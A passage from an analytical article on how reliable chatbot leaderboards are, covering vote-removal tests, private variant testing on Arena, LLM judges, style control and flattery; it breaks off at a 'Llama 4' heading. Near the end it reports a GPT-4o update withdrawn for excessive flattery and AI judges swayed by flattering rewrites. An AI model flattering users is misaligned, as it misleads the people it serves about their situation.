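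The researchers then removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores, so every reversal they report is real. But the method can miss smaller sets of votes whose removal would also reverse the ranking.

Removing two votes, or 0.003% of the votes, from the Arena data moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of a later version of GPT-4. In those two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th.

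A single vote still has very little effect on a model's score. If a model wins about half of 5,000 battles, deleting a loss that had only a 10% chance of happening raises its score by about an eighth of an Elo point. Two deletions can therefore reverse the order of two models only if they were a fraction of a point apart. The confidence intervals already showed that the votes hadn't settled which version of GPT-4 people preferred.

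The same search on other data gave these results:

| Data | Removals that changed first place | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Arena, AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

MT-bench uses 80 questions designed to test skills such as reasoning and writing, and its human judges were experts. Huang and colleagues suggest that the questions and the experts made its ranking more robust. They may be right, but MT-bench also compares only six models, and the top two may simply have been further apart. The basketball result supports this simpler explanation, because first place in that ranking was nearly as fragile as on Arena even though careless voters don't affect who wins a game.

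Random deletions change a ranking much less than targeted ones. When the researchers removed 1% of Arena's votes at random, the top model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. On every other dataset, the top model stayed first in all 100. The worst case matters mainly when there is reason to distrust the influential votes. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 examine the two votes from Arena, and it rated both as untypical of what users prefer. That is a reason to recheck them, but deleting votes because they are surprising would bias the ranking towards its existing order.

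Ranks based on confidence intervals were harder to change, but removing 29 of the Arena votes still let another model share first place. Any rule with a cut-off has this problem, because a small change in the votes can carry a model that falls just short of the cut-off past it.

### Removing, adding and reversing votes

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the method to adding and reversing votes. On the same Arena data, reversing three votes or adding nine was enough to change the leader. Its search needed five removals where Huang and colleagues had needed two, so such counts are best read as upper limits on the number of votes required. On MT-bench, changing the leader took 46 reversals, and no set of added votes worked within a limit of 5% of the data. Reversing a vote amounts to removing it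 and adding its opposite, which is why 46 reversals had the same effect as 92 removals.

The researchers also used a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked of two neighbouring models had to overtake the other by enough that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped. This took about 13 times as many changes on average.

The order as a whole seems stable in their results, although they describe it as fragile too. After thirty reversals chosen to disturb Arena's ranking as much as possible, the new ranking's Kendall's tau with the original was still about 0.985. With 64 models, about 15 of the 2,016 pairs changed order. A few votes can therefore decide which of two nearly tied models comes first, but they can't make a weak model rank among the strong ones.

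### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose a company enters ten identical copies of a model under different code names and publishes only the highest score. Each copy's score is off by a different amount, so the company will usually publish one that luck has raised. If the scores vary around the true value with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected excess is

$$\sigma\, m_N$$

where $m_N$ is the average size of the largest of $N$ random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two copies, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. For a model that wins half its battles, $\sigma$ is about 11 Elo points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000, which gives these results:

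| Identical copies | Excess, 1,000 votes each | Excess, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

The excess grows slowly with the number of copies and shrinks with the square root of the number of votes. Hays and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, entering copies helps a company even when voters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

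Real variants also differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing among them is real. Suppose ten variants have true scores with a standard deviation of 15 points, and each receives 1,000 votes. The highest measured score will be about 29 points above the family's average, with about 19 of those points due to a better model and 10 due to luck.

On a fixed test, identical copies of a model that gave the same answers would get the same score, so the company would gain nothing by entering more than one. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related variants may give only as many chances of a lucky score as 5 to 19 unrelated ones, depending on how strongly their scores are correlated. Similarity between variants reduces the chances of a lucky score less on Arena, because each variant gets different prompts, opponents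 and voters.

Selection inflates the top score even when nobody tests in private, because whoever comes first out of many entrants was probably lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks. Two of the 173 entries shared first place with 79.2%, which the paper estimates is 0.9 percentage points too high. The record rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

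One remedy is to choose the winner with one set of data and score it with another. The second set has its own errors, but they did not affect the choice.

### Private tests and unequal exposure

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that Arena gave a few large companies this kind of advantage. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the site. They combined records of two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 battles from the site to find models that companies were testing privately.

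"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 private models on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten. It found none from academic laboratories. A company could test several variants and put only the best one on the public leaderboard.

To test how much this could help, the researchers entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap is ordinary sampling error. But a company could still gain several places this way without improving its model.

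Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,059 and 1,097. That gap is about twice its standard error, so part of it may be real, but Singh and colleagues describe these scores as the lowest and highest they obtained.

They also found that some models appeared far more often than others. On its busiest day, a model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for one from the start-up Reka. Companies whose models appear more often get narrower margins of error and see more of the prompts that visitors write. The researchers estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% combined.

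More Arena data could help a developer tune a model to Arena's voters. When the researchers made Arena data 70% of a small model's training mix, the model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on Arena-Hard, a test built from Arena prompts. Its score on the general exam MMLU fell slightly.

### Arena's reply

Arena disputed most of these conclusions. It estimated that after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, selection raises a score by only about 11 points. This is close to the expected excess of 14 points in the table above, which falls to about 12 if ties count as half wins and make up 30% of votes, because the scores then vary less.

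Singh and colleagues had reported much larger gains from a simulation, although their figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a short technical note from Arena's side of the dispute, objects that such results depend entirely on how much the simulated variants differ. A 50-point gain from 20 variants would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, more than four times the sampling error after 3,000 votes, so most of the gain would come from real differences between the variants.

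Arena considers such gains legitimate, because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is a good defence of the published score, which would be roughly right for the chosen variant, but it is less convincing for comparisons between companies. If two companies are equally good at building models, and one tests 27 variants while the other enters its only candidate, the first will usually rank higher.

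Arena also replied that its testing rules had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, including vision models, since the start of 2025, and it said this was two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI had tested. Singh and colleagues say they didn't learn that others were testing several variants until after they contacted Arena about a different problem. These accounts could both be true, because a company can be allowed to test several variants without knowing that its rivals are doing so.

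The dispute about open models is mostly about what counts as open. Arena said open models made up 40.9% of its platform, not 8.8%. The lower figure excludes models whose weights are public but whose training data or code are not. If we include those models, Singh and colleagues' figures give 38.6%.

It is unclear how much Arena's data helps developers on Arena itself. Arena pointed out that the training experiment used a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge instead of human votes. But nobody has shown that the advantage disappears when people vote.

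### What has changed since

Arena first planned to mark a model's score as "provisional" if the company had tested more than ten variants at once. The label would stay until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* still contained this rule in December 2025. Under the current policy, Arena marks the score of any model it tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the model has "enough" fresh votes, but does not specify how many.

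If Arena pools fresh votes with the old ones, the excess shrinks only gradually. An excess of 11 points after 3,000 votes would fall to about 7 points after another 2,000 votes and to 1 point after another 30,000. If Arena scored the released model only on its fresh votes, this bias would disappear at once, but the margin of error would be wider at first.

Arena now normally requires 1,000 votes before listing a model, down from 3,000. New models appear sooner, but choosing the best of several variants can inflate a model's score about 1.7 times as much at 1,000 votes as at 3,000.

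Arena began reweighting battles in July 2025, and in September it began filtering out votes from people with anomalous voting patterns. It also keeps a public list of retired models. A company that gives Arena's visitors early access to a model must confirm in writing that it will release the same model.

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the result of every private test and to limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time. Arena has done neither, and companies may still withdraw a variant during testing. Private tests are common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reported more than 300 of them around the site's second anniversary, alongside more than 400 public models.

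### The rest of the field

The order of two models can also depend on which other models are included, as in the earlier example where removing B reversed A and C. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, checked how much this matters using about 100,000 Arena votes for 55 models. They removed one family at a time, such as all the Claude models, and recalculated the ranking of the rest.

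Including or excluding a model family moved other models by up to one to four places relative to each other. Claude models tended to have the largest effect, probably because the strongest of them had taken part in about 14,000 battles, more than any other model. Some models also ranked higher when other models from their family were included. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, moved up two places.

Leaving out a family also means losing its votes, which adds noise, so Fleisig and colleagues removed equal numbers of random votes for comparison. The loss of votes explained some but not all of the movement. The ChatGPT, Llama and Command R families raised some models by more than the random removals did.

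In a similar test with single models, 38% of models gained more from another model's inclusion or removal than from random removals. That figure may be too high. There were 54 other models to remove in each case but only five random trials for each removal, so some models would probably have beaten the random trials by luck.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from the 57,477 votes that Huang and colleagues used. That model took part in 6.2% of the votes, and removing it changed the ranks of 28 others, one of them by ten places. Here too, some of the movement must come from having fewer votes. Fleisig and colleagues show that deliberate manipulation can also change a model's rank substantially.

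Retiring a model, unlike deleting it, leaves its old votes in the fit. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena had officially listed only 47 as retired. Meanwhile, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

A simulation with four models and two kinds of task tested how retiring a model affects the ranking. Model B beat model D in 90% of battles on the first task but only 20% on the second. If D retired before the second task became common, B's rating still reflected its early wins over D but not the later battles, most of which it would have lost. The final order of the four models differed from the order when D stayed.

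Reweighting can't fully correct this problem. It changes how much the existing battles between B and D count, but it can't show how D would have done on the newer prompts.

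## Is comparing two outputs more reliable than rating each one?

A ranking also depends on the question its operator puts to the judges. The classical argument for comparison, illustrated earlier with a lenient and a strict judge, is that it removes differences in severity. In symbols, suppose judge $j$'s mark for answer $i$ is

$$m_{ij} = q_i - \alpha_j + e_{ij}$$

where $q_i$ is the answer's quality, $\alpha_j$ is the judge's severity and $e_{ij}$ is a random error. If the same judge considers A and B, the difference between her two impressions is

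$$m_{Aj} - m_{Bj} = q_A - q_B + e_{Aj} - e_{Bj}$$

and her severity has dropped out. Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, quotes a short version from Alastair Pollitt, who introduced the method to British exam research: "the judge's standard cancels out".

Separate ratings can also remove the effect of a judge's severity, if the same judge marks both A and B and we subtract one mark from the other, or if we adjust each judge's marks for her average. Comparison is therefore only worthwhile if it has some other advantage, such as smaller errors when a judge sees both answers together. It can't remove a bias that favours one answer over the other.

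### The same experts, both ways

The experts on Chinese painting discussed earlier both rated and compared the same paintings, which allows a direct test. In each category, a panel of five experts judged 50 paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, and could call a comparison a tie. Zhao and colleagues repeatedly split each panel in two, ranked the paintings from each half's judgments and correlated the two rankings. The average correlation was 0.836 for comparisons and 0.757 for ratings.

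The experts used the scale differently. Their average marks ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. But differences in severity can't fully explain the advantage of comparisons, because Kendall's W, which uses only the order in which each expert ranked the paintings, was also higher for comparisons (0.795) than for ratings (0.697). One likely reason is that an expert rating 50 paintings on a five-point scale has to give many of them the same mark. Another is that each expert made about 24 comparisons per painting for each quality, but gave it only one mark.

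To compare the two methods on single judgments, the researchers turned the marks into artificial comparisons of the same pairs, so that a painting with a 4 beat one with a 3. Agreement among the experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.373 for the real comparisons and 0.306 for the artificial ones. Part of this modest advantage may be due to familiarity, since the experts always rated the paintings first and compared them at least two days later.

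The comparisons took about 108 hours of the experts' time, and the ratings took about 7. By a standard formula, doubling the number of raters raises a reliability of $r$ to $2r/(1+r)$, which would raise the ratings' reliability from 0.757 to 0.86. If the added experts were like the first ones, the ratings would then have been more reliable than the comparisons and taken about 14 hours in total.

### Essays and exam marks

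Exam researchers call pairwise comparison *comparative judgement*. Teachers compare pairs of essays, and a Bradley-Terry model turns their choices into scores. In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (2018), Benton and Gallacher examined why this works, using 150 essays from an English exam for 16-year-olds. Sixteen experienced markers had compared random pairs, with about 13 comparisons per essay, and 17 other examiners had each marked all 150 essays.

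Benton and Gallacher replaced every real comparison with an artificial one, won by whichever essay one examiner had given the higher mark. Scores from the artificial comparisons predicted the pupils' results in other English assessments about as well as scores from the real ones. The examiners who gave the marks had never marked this exam before, so if anything the test favoured the real comparisons. Adjusting single marks for each examiner's average and spread also removed almost half of the advantage that random comparisons had over single marking. In this study, comparative judgement did well because it combined many judgements of each essay and corrected for differences in severity, both of which are possible with ordinary marks.

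A comparison took 3.5 minutes, while marking one essay took an estimated 7 minutes. Benton and Gallacher count this as four times the speed, because each comparison covers two essays. But a comparison only shows which essay the judge preferred, so producing a score takes many of them. Each essay was compared 13 times. With the time for each comparison split between its two essays, the judges spent about 23 minutes per essay, more than three times as long as marking it once.

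### A reliability coefficient that can mislead

Studies of comparative judgement usually report *scale separation reliability*:

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{V - E}{V}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the fitted scores and $E$ is the average of their squared standard errors. If $V$ is 4 and $E$ is 1, the SSR is 0.75, which should mean that three quarters of the variance reflects real differences between essays.

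Many systems choose pairs adaptively to save time. A comparison adds information in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the first item wins, so an evenly matched pair is nearly three times as informative as one that splits 90 to 10. Kimbell describes a system for design portfolios that drew its first pairs at random, then matched portfolios with the same number of wins, and later looked for pairs with odds of about 2 to 1. Using this system, 28 judges ranked 357 portfolios with fewer than 6% of the possible pairs. Reported reliabilities were very high, such as the 0.97 for 564 geography essays in Whitehouse and Pollitt's (2012) *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*.

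However, *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce an SSR above 0.8 from random data. If all the essays are equally good and the judges toss coins, some essays will have three wins after three rounds by luck. The software then pairs these essays with each other, and the winner rises further because it has beaten an opponent with a high score. It rarely meets a low-scoring essay, which would have an even chance of beating it and showing that its score is too high. The scores spread out, but the standard errors don't account for the effect of luck on the choice of pairs. If $V$ grows from 4 to 9 and $E$ stays at 1, the SSR rises from 0.75 to 0.89 even though the ranking is no better.

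Real essays show the same pattern. Benton and Gallacher report an SSR of 0.97 for adaptive comparisons of their 150 essays and 0.72 for random ones, yet the random comparisons predicted the pupils' other results better. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) reports that the usual penalties on extreme scores don't remove the bias, and that the company Digital Assess made its pairing less adaptive because of such concerns.

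Kinnear, Jones and Davies, in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, describe split-halves reliability as the other widely used estimate. It compares the scores from two groups of judges, as in the painting study. A hospital that asks a few doctors to compare chatbots' answers could use it with randomly drawn pairs, and should plan for many comparisons. *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* (2022) recommends 41 per item, though the right number depends on the number of items and how much they differ. A few lucky early wins matter much less on Arena, where most models have thousands of votes.

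### Five tests with language models

If one language model marks every answer, comparison has no differences in severity between judges to remove. It could still help if the model judges better when it sees both answers, but the evidence on this conflicts.

In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) tested eight models as judges of paired answers in 47 language varieties. The models used a detailed rubric to mark each answer from 1 to 5 for qualities such as fluency and tone, seeing either one answer at a time or both together. The researchers inferred which answer was better from the marks, rather than asking the models directly, and counted equal marks as a tie. Seeing both answers raised agreement with the human verdict of win, loss or tie from 41% to 57% on average. Adding three marked examples to the single-answer prompt hardly changed agreement. However, the human raters had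 also seen both answers side by side, so the condition with higher agreement was also the one that matched how the researchers collected the human marks.

Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, got a different result with political texts. Five open models judged how much fear of immigration a survey answer expressed, how negative a campaign advertisement was, and how much a speaker in Congress was grandstanding. Pairwise comparisons worked better than raw marks from 1 to 9. When the models gave marks, they used a few of them far too often. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gave most advertisements a 1 or an 8.

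The researchers then used the probabilities that the model assigned to every possible mark. If it gives 6 a probability of 60%, 7 a probability of 30% and 8 a probability of 10%, the weighted mark is 6.5 instead of 6. With this change and five examples in the prompt, separate marks equalled or beat comparisons. For Qwen 2.5 72B, these were the rank correlations with scores based on human comparisons:

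| Texts | Separate marks | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Negative advertisements | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Grandstanding | 0.66 | 0.56 |

Since the human scores came from comparisons, this is good evidence that rating each text separately can recover their order. Comparisons were still closer to the human scores in absolute terms for two of the three sets of texts, so they may be preferable when the size of the differences between texts matters.

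In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested how easily irrelevant features sway models acting as judges. Four open models judged pairs of answers, and another model then rewrote the answer each judge had rejected to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its content. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when they compared the two answers directly, but in only 9% when they scored each answer separately.

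The 9% could partly reflect insensitivity, since a judge that gives most answers the same mark will rarely switch. A second experiment by Tripathi and colleagues counts against this. They used instructions that a computer could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and made answers that broke them sound assertive. Comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the assertive answer broke only one or two of three instructions, but separate marks still put the correct answer first about as often as before.

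In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models judged pairs of answers to 29 tasks, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that task. Verdicts were nearly stable on about half of the tasks, but on one task, no verdict reached half of the 50 trials. The average marks for the two answers differed by only 0.19 points out of ten for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

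Yagubyan concludes that comparison can turn a negligible difference into an apparent winner. That warning is fair, but the study doesn't show that rating each answer is more reliable. A single rating had a margin of error of about 1.2 points, far larger than the typical gap between two answers. Yagubyan also chose two good answers for every task, so comparisons would probably be more consistent on answers that varied more in quality.

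*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge on 7,000 pairs of answers to Arena prompts. When GPT-5 rated each answer separately from 0 to 100, 59.8% of pairs tied because it used only about 20 different ratings. When it compared the two answers directly, 3.9% tied. Counting ties as half right, its agreement with the dataset's reference scores rose from 60.5% with ratings to 80.6% with comparisons. Among pairs with tied ratings but different reference scores, it picked the better answer 78.5% of the time when comparing, so it could detect real differences that its ratings did not record.

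### What could reconcile them

The studies used the words "rating" and "comparison" for quite different procedures:

| | Separate judgment | Comparison | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitehouse and colleagues | Mark with a rubric | Two marks, side by side | Comparison |
| Licht and colleagues | Weighted mark, five examples | A or B | Marks, or equal |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Weighted mark | A, B or tie | Marks |
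| Yagubyan | Plain mark | A, B or tie | Unclear |
| Landesberg | Plain mark | A, B or tie | Comparison |

Most of the results make sense if comparison makes a judge more sensitive to small differences of every kind. If one letter to a landlord deserves 8.3 and another 7.9, a judge that gives whole marks may score both 8, while a comparison can reveal the better one. But if the letters are equally good and one sounds more confident, a judge comparing them may prefer that one. This would explain why comparison helped in Landesberg's study, where the pairs mostly differed in quality, but hurt in the study by Tripathi and colleagues, which added differences that should not have mattered.

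Weighting marks by their probabilities recovers some of the small differences that whole-number marks lose, which would explain why separate marks worked much better in Licht and colleagues' study than in Landesberg's. These probabilities aren't fully available for many commercial models, but a developer could instead average the marks from several runs, which costs more.

Rubrics and examples give the judge something to measure an answer against, as a second answer does. In MENLO, the rubric raised agreement with human verdicts by about 2.5 percentage points when the judge saw one answer and by about 1 point when it saw two. Examples were more useful in the political study, perhaps because its texts varied widely. Ordering hundreds of different texts is easier than judging which of two answers to one prompt is better. In Landesberg's data, GPT-5's marks correlated at 0.47 with the reference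 scores across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt.

Judges may rarely declare a tie even when they are allowed to. Tripathi and colleagues gave judges a tie option on answers of equal quality, and the judges chose it only 2–7% of the time, though they gave the two answers equal marks in 85–93% of cases when rating them. Forcing a choice does little harm when many people vote independently, because their votes will split about evenly between equally good answers. But a single language model can repeat the same arbitrary choice, and its verdicts then won't show that the answers were equally good.

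No study varied all of these features together, so this explanation is partly conjecture. Most of the judge models were small or are now several generations old.

### Swapping the order

A comparison has a source of error that separate marks avoid, because one answer has to come first. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, describe position bias in terms of probabilities. Let $p_{AB}$ be the probability that the judge gives to A when A comes first, and $p_{BA}$ the probability that it gives to B when B comes first. For an unbiased judge they add up to 1. The usual correction averages the two orders:

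$$p'_{AB} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p_{AB} + 1 - p_{BA}\right)$$

If a judge favours A with 80% probability when A is first, and B with 60% probability when B is first, the corrected figure for A is 60%, the average of 80% and 40%. Randomising the order also balances the bias over many pairs, but any single verdict may still depend on which answer came first.

Averaging an answer's win rates across the two orders can identify the better answer but understate its advantage. Suppose that without position bias answer A would have log-odds of 1 against answer B, or a 73% chance of winning, and that coming first adds 2 to an answer's log-odds. A then wins 95% of the time in first place and 27% in second, which averages to 61%. The average still favours A, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such figures would place the two answers too close together. Averaging the log-odds instead would recover the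 correct value in this example.

Swapping the order also can't distinguish a judge that finds two answers equally good from one that always picks the first, since both end up at 50%. It doesn't remove a preference for some feature of the answers either, because the feature moves with the answer. Tripathi and colleagues combined both orders throughout, and the judges still switched in 35% of comparisons. Qian and colleagues found that circular preferences also remained and some judges were much less consistent than others.

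It can be hard to tell whether a bias comes from position. Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o mini, acting as the judge, preferred the first answer on 72% of tasks. But it had also written the first answer for every task, so it may have favoured its own writing.

### Choosing a protocol

Separate marks suit tasks with criteria that a judge can check one answer at a time, such as whether a letter cites the right law. They also work well when answers must meet a minimum standard, or when there are too many answers to compare. Marks from several people need to be corrected for how strictly each person marks, and a language model's marks should be weighted or averaged to preserve small differences.

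Comparison is more useful than rating for choosing between two similar answers to the same prompt when nobody can write down exactly what makes one better. It also suits a public site like Arena, where each visitor judges too few answers to estimate how harshly they rate. A landlord-letter service could combine comparison and rating by showing the judge both letters together, once in each order, and asking for a score for each letter. Equal scores would count as a tie.

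Yagubyan found that taking the majority of 11 verdicts was enough, on average, to match the judge's own 50-trial verdict 95% of the time. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, reduced the share of dissenting verdicts from about 14% to 3% for one judge and 8% for the other. Both results measure how well a judge agrees with itself, so whichever protocol the service chooses, it should check a sample of the verdicts against something other than the same judge.

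Suppose a judge picks the better letter 70% of the time on four fifths of prompts. On the remaining fifth, the worse letter sounds more authoritative, and the judge picks the better one only 20% of the time. A single verdict is then right 60% of the time. If the service takes the majority of a very large number of verdicts on each prompt, accuracy rises to 80% and the result hardly ever changes from one run to the next. But the majority verdict is wrong on every prompt in the last fifth, and its consistency makes those errors easy to mistake for reliable results.

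## Do votes measure quality or only appeal?

The standard for checking a verdict depends on what the score is supposed to mean. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, explains that in modern psychological testing, validity is a property of a particular interpretation of the scores, not of the test itself. Each interpretation of Arena's votes, such as that the top model is the most capable or the most truthful, therefore needs its own evidence.

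### Four readings of a score

*Immediate liking* is how much an answer appeals to the voter as she reads it. *Helpfulness* is how well it gives her what she wanted. *Correctness* is whether its claims are true. *Capability* is what the model can do across a wide range of tasks, including tasks that Arena's visitors never submit.

A psychologist would look for three kinds of evidence to support one of these readings. Scores should agree with other measures of the same attribute (*convergent* evidence), should not correlate with unrelated things (*discriminant* evidence), and should predict later events that depend on the attribute (*predictive* evidence).

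| Reading | Should agree with | Should not follow | Should forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate liking | Voters' own ratings of the answers | Which answer is on the left | What similar visitors choose next |
| Helpfulness | Users' verdicts after acting on the answer | Padding | Whether the landlord repairs the boiler |
| Correctness | Experts' fact-checks | A confident tone | How many errors turn up later |
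| Capability | Hard tests with an answer key | Length and layout | Success on new, harder tasks |

Immediate liking needs the least evidence, because a vote is almost a direct report of it.

In 2004 the Dutch psychologist Denny Borsboom and his colleagues proposed a stricter standard. As Lin summarises it, a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the thing measured and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. Correlation alone can't establish this. For example, schoolchildren's shoe size correlates with their reading ability because both increase with age, but shoe size doesn't measure reading ability.

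Correctness meets Borsboom's first condition, that the attribute exists, because a letter either cites a real law or it doesn't. It meets the second, that differences in the attribute cause differences in the votes, only when voters notice those differences. It is less clear that helpfulness meets the first condition, because a letter that suits one tenant may be useless to another. A model may therefore have no single degree of helpfulness until we choose a set of users and prompts. Borsboom's view also suggests that changing one attribute of an answer, while keeping the rest the same, and seeing whether the votes change would be a better test than correlation.

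### Evidence that votes track quality

In early 2024, Arena's researchers had experts re-judge a sample of battles and fact-check the answers. The experts agreed with the original voters in 72–83% of cases and with each other in 79–90%. This is encouraging, but the sample compared GPT-4 Turbo with two much weaker models, and casual voters are more likely to agree with experts when one answer is plainly worse.

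Votes also seem to track correctness when people can see the result. In *Computer Agent Arena* (2026), users compared AI agents that operate a computer. Across 2,201 votes on 12 agents, correctness influenced preference most, although users also favoured agents that interacted well and corrected their own mistakes. Yet the resulting ranking was strikingly different from the agents' ranking on fixed benchmarks. Either the votes or the benchmarks could be wrong, or they could cover different tasks.

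Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, estimated that improvements in models' intelligence accounted for 61% of the average user's gain from better models and 71% of the gain on coding. If this is about right, voters respond to substance, but a good part of what they value is something other than intelligence. These percentages depend on how well a statistical model of demand can separate intelligence from an AI model's other traits.

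Agreement with other rankings is weaker evidence that votes measure quality than it looks. Xu and colleagues ran a round robin with an AI judge and got a ranking very close to Arena's. But if people and AI judges prefer the same kind of answer, their rankings will agree whether or not that kind of answer is better.

Benchmarks with answer keys avoid this problem, but *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that the general ability that standard statistical methods extract from their results is often a stand-in for the model's size. Companies that can afford large models can probably also afford to polish their answers. Arena scores could then correlate with benchmark scores even if voters responded only to the polish, because both would tend to rise with model size.

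In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists, who distrusted leaderboards but all preferred those based on votes to those based on fixed tests. Five had known little or nothing about vote-based leaderboards beforehand. The interviewees' preference shows that voting looks like a sensible way to test a chatbot, which psychologists call *face validity*, but it doesn't settle whether votes measure quality.

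### Style control

Longer answers with headings and bullet points tend to win votes. To estimate how much, statisticians add terms for style to the Bradley-Terry formula, just as Arena added one for the answer on the left. With length alone, it becomes

$$\text{log-odds of A over B} = u_A - u_B + \beta\,(\ln L_A - \ln L_B)$$

where $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the lengths of the two answers and $\beta$ is the pull of length. The fit can estimate $\beta$ separately from the scores because lengths vary from one battle to the next, and the model that is usually brief sometimes writes the longer answer.

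Suppose A wins 60% of its battles against B, a lead of 70 Elo points, and A's answers are typically twice as long as B's. If $\beta$ is 0.5, length adds $0.5 \times \ln 2$, or 0.35, to A's log-odds. That equals 60 Elo points, so A's adjusted lead is only 10. If the two models wrote equally long answers, we would expect A to win about 51% of the time.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced an adjustment of this kind for length and formatting, partly to find out why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and the Claude models so low. With the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had a much larger effect than formatting.

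The effect of style also depends on the task. In August 2025 Arena noticed that style influenced votes differently when models searched the web, so it went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model for its web search ranking while it studied the difference.

### What the adjustment removes

Suppose numbered steps help tenants find the deadline in a letter. Voters then have a good reason to prefer the numbered letter, but style control attributes their preference to formatting and removes it from the model's score. If numbered steps only made the letter look thorough, the same votes would give the same $\beta$, and removing the preference would be right. The votes can't distinguish these cases, but the service could by testing how quickly tenants find the deadline in the same letter with and without numbered steps.

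In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer scientists compared research proposals written by AI systems. When the systems were of similar strength, the experts chose the longer proposal as better overall 55.8% of the time. Although this preference seems small, correcting for length changed the ranking considerably, and the new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the original.

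The length correction had the largest effect on specificity, where the correlation was 0.75 and the longer proposal won 58.7% of the time. The experts' instructions defined specificity as concrete technical detail, such as particular loss functions and evaluation metrics. Such detail makes a proposal longer, so correcting for length penalises some proposals for including what the experts were looking for.

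Style control can also attribute too much to style. If a model writes longer answers when it has more to contribute, part of $\beta$ reflects content. A style-controlled score is best read as an estimate of how people would vote if the answers had the same length and layout. A model that drops sharply under style control owes much of its ordinary position to presentation, but neither the ordinary score nor the style-controlled one measures only substance.

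### Flattery

Words and bullet points are easy to count, but flattery is harder to detect because it depends on whether the praise is deserved. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* expanded the style terms to include the number of emojis and a five-step scale of tone, from very negative to very positive. LMArena warned that a positive tone might correlate with better answers for reasons the analysis doesn't capture.

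Tone is also only loosely related to flattery, so looking for exclamation marks would not reliably identify flattering answers. A chatbot can tell a tenant in neutral language that her weak legal claim is strong, or tell her warmly that it will fail.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. Users who tested it before release had seemed to like it. Votes are a poor safeguard against flattery because the person being flattered is also the judge. A third party, such as another AI model, could judge the answers instead, but Tripathi and colleagues found that AI judges are easily swayed too.

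### Llama 4

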